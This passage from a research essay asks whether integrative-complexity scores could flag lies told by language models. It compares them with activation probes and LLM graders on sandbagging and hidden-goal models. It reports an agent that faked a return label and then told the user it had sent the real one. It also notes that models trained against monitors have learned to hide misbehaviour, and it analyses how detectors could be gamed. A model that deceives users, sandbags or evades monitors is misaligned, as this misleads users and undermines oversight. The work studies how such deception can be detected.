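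Finally, the researchers would set a threshold using some models and topics and test it on others. Detectors often fail at this step. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on kinds of lie that were missing from the training data, and their average AUCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.48, no better than guessing. A probe trained on part of each test set averaged 0.93 on the rest, so the models' activity contained a usable signal, but the other probes had learned the wrong one. A complexity threshold might transfer better because there is so little to fit, but only a test on new models could establish that. Models that never lied in Zhang and colleagues' tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, could contribute only honest answers.

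### How accurate the rivals are

Complexity scores would have to compete with much stronger detectors. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model had knowingly stated a falsehood. They tested the probes on agents that were secretly working on a side task. The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks. The best language models did almost as well, with AUCs of 0.977 and 0.976, when they judged the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning.

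In another test, two versions of a model both denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one had it. A probe distinguished the true denials from the false ones with an AUC of 0.995. No score based on the wording of the denial could do this, not even a complexity score from perfect coders, because the same words can be true from one model and false from the other.

The probes were less reliable across the full set of eight models with hidden goals. They had AUCs above 0.90 on five of the models, but only 0.63 on one trained to do badly at maths. The researchers suspect that this model didn't "believe" it had the goal when they asked, and the AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried a much simpler method, in which they asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and measured the probability of an admission.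 This did about as well overall, with a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

Earlier results were much worse. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, where guessing scores 0.5. Two kinds of probe and a method based on follow-up questions had medians of 0.81 to 0.85 when models lied because of a prompt, but only 0.50 to 0.65 when models had been trained to lie. A judge model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies that were visible there. Hollinsworth and colleagues got good results on most of the same trained models, so better training data and more flexible probes probably account for much of the improvement.

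Language models can also grade transcripts for lies. In Hopkins and colleagues' study, Qwen3-235B reached AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Some of the lies were easy to detect because the system prompt openly told the model to lie. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, raised its AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lies it had seen in training, but its AUC on new kinds was between 0.70 and 0.75. Sandbagging was the hardest to detect for graders trained on other lies.

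A detector with a high AUC may still catch few lies at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.979 but caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of neutral turns. At 5 per cent it caught all 37. The runs averaged 16 turns, so if errors were independent, a 1 per cent rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15 per cent of honest runs of that length. Cooney and colleagues found a threshold error in the released code for an influential 2025 probe. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate from at least 96 per cent to 73.2 per cent.

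### Would complexity add anything?

A weak detector can still improve a strong one if the two make different mistakes. When their errors are independent, the best combination has a *d* of √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²). A detector with an AUC of 0.95 has a *d* of about 2.3. Adding a trained coder's complexity scores, with the assumed *d* of 0.8, would raise the AUC to 0.96, while adding AutoIC's paragraph scores would leave it at 0.95. Complexity scores would help a weaker detector more. The fine-tuned grader had an AUC of about 0.70 on new kinds of lie. The coder's scores would raise an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78, and AutoIC's would raise it to 0.72.

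Even these estimated gains are optimistic. A language model that grades an answer reads the same text as the complexity coder, so the two would probably make some of the same mistakes. Complexity scores also have to detect lies that the other methods miss, and when a model sandbags on a multiple-choice test, there is no prose to score.

Many of the agents' lies also give a complexity coder little to score. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to forward a return label for a cabinet, but the attached label was unreadable. The agent wrote its own "return label" file, emailed it, and told the user it had sent the printable label. It got a higher task-completion score than an agent that admitted the problem. A reader can catch this lie by comparing the agent's report with the record of what it did, since the report's text is only a plain description of an email.

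Complexity is most likely to help with long, opinionated advice from a model whose internal activity outsiders can't inspect. A specialised detector for such advice seems reasonable. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the best single probe averaged an AUC of 0.72 across ten deception datasets, while choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.80. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.80 is an upper bound. Someone using a complexity score would have to know in advance that any lie would take the form of persuasive advice.

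In the driving-fee experiment, the researchers could have a capable model rate each answer for signs of lying, then check whether the two complexity scores improved its predictions on new topics. If the model had the traffic counts, it could compare them with the answer, and the scores would probably add nothing. The scores would be more likely to help if the model saw only the advice, as a member of the public would.

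## Whether prompting or training would defeat the measure

A complexity score that picked out lies in one model could stop working if the model started to write differently. A user might cause this by asking for a more balanced answer, or for a more detailed case for one side. Developers might cause it unintentionally by rewarding balanced and detailed answers because customers like them. They might also use the score itself in training, by penalising all answers with suspicious scores.

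A detector could flag answers that combine low dialectical complexity with high elaborative complexity, the pattern Conway and colleagues found when people argued against their own attitudes. The table shows how each kind of pressure would probably affect such a detector.

| Pressure | Dialectical complexity | Elaborative complexity | Likely effect on the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for balance | rises | may not change | misses more lies |
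| Request for a detailed case for one side | falls | rises | flags honest advocacy |
| Reward for balanced, thorough answers | rises | rises | old thresholds no longer fit |
| Penalty for flagged answers | rises | falls | lies look like honest answers |

All four rows are inferences. No one appears to have published a study in which prompting or training changed the integrative complexity of language models' writing and qualified coders scored the results. There is more evidence on what people do.

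### What examples and courses do to people's scores

In *Cueing Complex Thought* (Houck, 2013), people read a paragraph of higher or lower integrative complexity and then wrote their opinion, either on the same topic or on an unrelated one. Reading the more complex paragraphs didn't make their own writing more complex in either case.

Kugler and Coleman (2020) got the opposite result with a stronger prompt in *Get Complicated*. They recruited 88 people in Germany, in pairs who disagreed about euthanasia, abortion or the punishment of sexual offenders. Before discussing the topic, both members of each pair read a text about it. One version opened with a statement that considering different perspectives is important, and related the opposing arguments to each other. The other emphasized the importance of a clear perspective and presented the view the reader disagreed with as a mere counterargument.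 Each pair then talked for about 20 minutes and tried to write a joint statement. Afterwards, each person wrote down their own thoughts.

Those thoughts averaged 4.20 among people who had read the complex text and 2.47 among those who had read the simple one, a difference of about two standard deviations. Compared with what people had written before the session, scores rose by 1.62 points in the complex condition and fell by 0.48 in the simple one.

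The text probably accounts for only part of this. All 22 pairs in the complex condition managed to write a joint statement, compared with 10 of 22 in the simple condition, and writing a statement with an opponent is practice in integration. In a pilot where 61 people read one of the texts and then wrote a statement, the difference was 0.52 standard deviations and only just significant.

Kugler and Coleman acknowledge that the texts may have signalled what the researchers expected. This is a weakness in a study of conflict, but it matters much less for whether a prompt can change a score, because a prompt is meant to tell a language model what is expected.

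Courses that teach people to think more complexly have had mixed results. *Preventing violent extremism through value complexity* (Liht and Savage, 2013) evaluated a 16-hour course for young British Muslims. Participants watched Muslim speakers with conflicting views, then used role play and discussion to explore the values behind each view. The median score in group discussions rose from 1 in the first session to 3 in the last. But when 54 participants wrote answers to moral dilemmas before and after the course, their average score rose only from 2.08 to 2.12.

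The study had no comparison group, and the two discussions covered different subjects. In the first, participants debated whether a halal McDonald's hamburger is truly Islamic, while the last was partly about the course and their own projects. The rise could be due to either the course or the change of subject. Participants may also have learned what the facilitators liked to hear, and this would probably affect a discussion more than a written answer.

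*Developing cognitive complexity and value pluralism within prevention curricula* (Savage, Tutton and colleagues, 2020) reports that written scores rose after an eight-hour course in English secondary schools. The 199 pupils wrote about a group they belonged to and a group very different from their own. In the part of the study with a comparison group, the average score rose from 1.51 to 2.34 among pupils who took the course. It also rose from 1.69 to 2.08 among those who didn't, perhaps because they had already practised the test. The course therefore added about 0.44 points, but this estimate is shaky because the comparison pupils came from only two schools, both volunteers, with gains of 0.51 and 0.06 points. *Preventing Violent Extremism in Kenya through Value Complexity* (Savage, Khan and Liht) also reports a rise in written scores after a course.

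Even so, a change of 0.44 points is larger than the quarter of a point that people lost in the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues when they had to defend a position they had already taken, so a few hours of lessons may change a score more than motivated reasoning does.

### A score that depends on the company

Savage and colleagues report that proponents of the measure consider it almost impossible to fake because changes in thinking happen below awareness. Proponents allow for a small amount of impression management but say that experienced coders can easily spot and exclude it. This argument relies on a view of how thinking works, not on an experiment in which people tried to fake a score and coders tried to catch them. Repke and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from their studies of lies, that people manipulate complexity to get what they want.

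Even if the proponents are right that nobody can change their complexity on purpose, the score would still change with the situation. Expecting an audience may be enough to change it, though the accountability experiments had conflicting results on that. *Effects of Group Status and Cognitive Appraisal Prime on Integrative Complexity* reports two experiments on group decisions in which members of a minority showed more complexity than members of the majority, although being in a minority doesn't make people more honest.

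Integrative complexity reflects a speaker's state of mind, but it also depends on the audience. A liar who has never heard of the measure may therefore get an honest person's score just by addressing the right audience.

### Asking a model for more complexity

Like Houck's readers, language models don't simply copy the complexity of what they are given. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared prompts for emails, job applications and resignation letters with the models' responses. The complexity of the prompt was mostly a poor predictor of the complexity of the response. The strongest link, for the number of different words in job applications, accounted for 34 per cent of the variation. For measures of style, the figure was 8 per cent at most. The study measured vocabulary, readability and tone rather than integrative complexity, so the result is only a parallel to Houck's.

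An explicit request has a larger but uneven effect. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) asked models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to write five versions of an answer to each of 98 scientific questions, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. They then checked whether length, the share of unfamiliar words and the number of separate facts all increased at every step.

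Length was easy to increase, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so at every step for 99 per cent of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model at adding unfamiliar words, increased them steadily for only 46 per cent of the questions and increased facts steadily for 33 per cent. Sometimes a longer answer contained fewer unfamiliar words and fewer facts, because the model used the extra space to explain things more simply.

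The models had more control than readers might infer from these figures. If the five versions had come in random order, unfamiliar words would have increased at every step for fewer than 1 per cent of questions. The models struggled mostly at the upper levels, where they had to make an explanation for a senior researcher harder than one for a postdoctoral researcher. That is a rather odd task, and many human experts might not know how to do it either. The models are also about a year old.

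Panigrahi and August measured how hard a text is to read, not its integrative complexity. An explanation of how to trap nanoparticles could be extremely technical and contain no judgement to score. Their study is still a reason to check more than length when testing requests for complexity. If a model responds to such a request mainly by writing more, a researcher who looks only at length will think the request worked, while a trained coder may give the original and the longer version the same score.

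There is also some evidence about how balanced models' essays are. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays that people had written for *New York Times* debates with essays by five language models on the same questions. Where a question had two clear sides, 76.1 per cent of the human essays took a strong stance, compared with 63.4 per cent of the models' essays. Asking the models for sets of essays that differed as much as possible reduced the share in favour of the proposition from 56.1 to 49.6 per cent, almost exactly the human figure. It did not bring the strength of the models' stances to the human level.

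The prompt told the models to vary their claims, supporting arguments and structure, but not how strongly they argued, so the result doesn't show that they can't argue more forcefully when asked. It does suggest that a model can change sides and keep its usual manner. This is a problem for a complexity study, because a model that switches to a view it rejects may keep its hedges and concessions, and the lie would then lack the one-sidedness the detector relies on.

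### Satisfying a program and satisfying a reader

How easily a model can control its score depends on whether a person or a program does the scoring. Wording alone can raise the score from a program that counts phrases, such as AutoIC, and models may produce such wording without trying. The title of *I understand your perspective* (2026) comes from a phrase that three older models often used to begin their arguments against someone's opinion. Expressions of trust like this one appeared in nearly all the models' replies but were among the rarest features of human comments that had changed someone's mind.

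Opening politely isn't the same as recognising a second view. Here is an invented reply to an opponent of the city-centre driving fee:

> I understand your perspective. But every serious study supports the fee, and the people who oppose it haven't read them.

A trained coder would give this a 1. The reverse also happens. Nyberg (2019), in *Philosophical Investigations on Integrative Complexity*, points out that very simple language can convey a complex structure of thought. For example:

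> Cars make our street loud. Cars also bring my gran to see me. If we get a quieter street, I'll see less of my gran.

This would probably score 4 or 5, because the writer values two things and explains that more of one means less of the other. A program would find very little in it to count.

To satisfy a human coder, or a language model that reads for meaning, a writer has to present a second legitimate perspective and connect it to the first. Adding a phrase isn't enough, but current models can surely do what is required, and they don't have to be honest to do it, since the perspectives only have to be plausible. Nyberg adds that coders need to know the subject. Someone who doesn't know that amateur and professional boxing have different rules can't judge whether an argument about those rules makes sense, and may mistake a confused argument for a complex one. A model that knows more about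 a subject than its coder could get credit for a trade-off that doesn't exist.

Pfründer and colleagues found that language models can rewrite people's false statements so that a deception classifier classifies them as true. Their classifier didn't measure integrative complexity, so it is an open question whether a complexity scorer would be harder to defeat.

### Rewards for a pleasing style

Developers could interfere with lie detection without meaning to, because much of a chatbot's training rewards answers that people prefer. Kim and colleagues found that evaluators meant to reflect human preferences favoured models' essays over human ones, and common arguments over unusual ones. When the researchers asked five models whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five mainly argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop chasing total sterility, while only two of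 nine human writers argued this. If training rewards such careful middle positions, dialectical scores will probably rise for both honest and deceptive answers.

People who write with a model's help also tend to take more neutral positions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of a model was associated with a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that stayed neutral. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but people with access chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

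A neutral essay can score low on complexity: a writer who says only that it's hard to know would get a 1 or a 2. Editing by a model can even remove complexity. In one example from the same study, a student's paragraph about self-driving cars gave the case for and against them, granted that both sides had valid points, and came out in favour. GPT-5-mini's revision kept the benefits and the conclusion but reduced the case against to a remark that the technology is imperfect. The student's version would almost certainly get the higher dialectical score.

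Models also make texts more alike when they rewrite them. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that texts varied less in linguistic complexity after a model rewrote them, whatever kind of improvement the prompt asked for. Linguistic complexity is again a measure of language rather than of integrative complexity.

If training made complexity scores vary less, the effect on a detector would depend on whether the gap between lies and honest answers also shrank. In the previous section's example, the gap was 1.2 points, the standard deviation was 1.5 and the AUC was 0.71. If a style reward cut the standard deviation to 1 without changing the gap, the AUC would rise to 0.80. If it also cut the gap to 0.4 points, the AUC would fall to 0.61. The second outcome seems more likely, since the same training would shape both honest and deceptive answers, but nobody has measured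 it.

### Penalising what the detector flags

Using the score in training would put far more pressure on it. Some models trained against a monitor have learned to hide their misbehaviour instead of stopping it. No one appears to have tried this with integrative complexity, so the consequences have to be calculated by treating the score as a weak detector.

In the previous section's example, a trained coder's scores flagged 20 lies and 495 honest answers. If developers penalised all 515, the model would mostly learn to change how it writes when telling the truth. If the model lied much more often, a larger share of the penalties would fall on lies, but most lies would still go unflagged.

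Among honest answers, the penalty would fall on those that make a good case for one side. Suppose a parent asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism. A model replies that it doesn't, then explains how the vaccine protects the child and babies too young to have it. This answer might score 1 for dialectical and 3 for elaborative complexity, so the detector would flag it. The model could avoid the penalty by treating the autism claim as a legitimate view, which would make its answer worse even though its score would look more honest.

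The lies might also become more convincing. Houck's participants were more likely to agree with complex opinions than with simple ones, and found them more persuasive and thought-provoking. Houck hadn't predicted this, and the opinions came from the experimenter, not from liars. But if the finding holds, a model that learned to add fair-sounding concessions to its lies would evade the detector and persuade more readers.

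### Where the pressure would be weaker

These problems arise only when someone requests or rewards a certain score. If no one announces the score or trains on it, there is much less pressure to distort it, and even a crude measure can be informative. In earlier research that Karvetski and colleagues cite, AutoIC's dialectical score was one of the two strongest predictors of forecasters' accuracy. Forecasters had no obvious reason to write for AutoIC, so its phrase counts could reflect how they reasoned. In Karvetski and colleagues' newer study, however, a combination of AutoIC and other older tools predicted accuracy only weakly.

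Keeping the score secret would protect it from deliberate gaming but not from ordinary changes in style. If a company makes its next model more even-handed because customers asked for that, the old threshold will be wrong. Anyone using the score would have to set a new threshold for every new model, using answers already known to be honest or deceptive.

Comparing a model with itself under different incentives, as in the driving-fee experiment, would partly correct for the effect of training on scores. If training adds a point to every dialectical score, the difference between the model's honest and deceptive answers stays the same. The comparison fails if training makes the model discuss both sides in the same way in every answer, because honest and deceptive answers then get the same score.

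The measure is probably safest as a research tool, used on models that have finished training and not to decide which model to release. If a company scores ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, it has selected for a good score even without training on it.

Researchers could test how fragile the measure is before anyone relies on it. They could prompt a model for honest and deceptive answers supporting the driving fee, and add a request for balance to half the prompts of each kind. With 100 answers in each of the four groups, a coder would need about 13 hours to score them. If deceptive answers still scored differently from honest ones when both prompts asked for balance, a simple prompt wouldn't be enough to defeat the measure. Researchers could similarly test the effect of style rewards by scoring an open model's answers before and after its developers trained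 it on human preferences.
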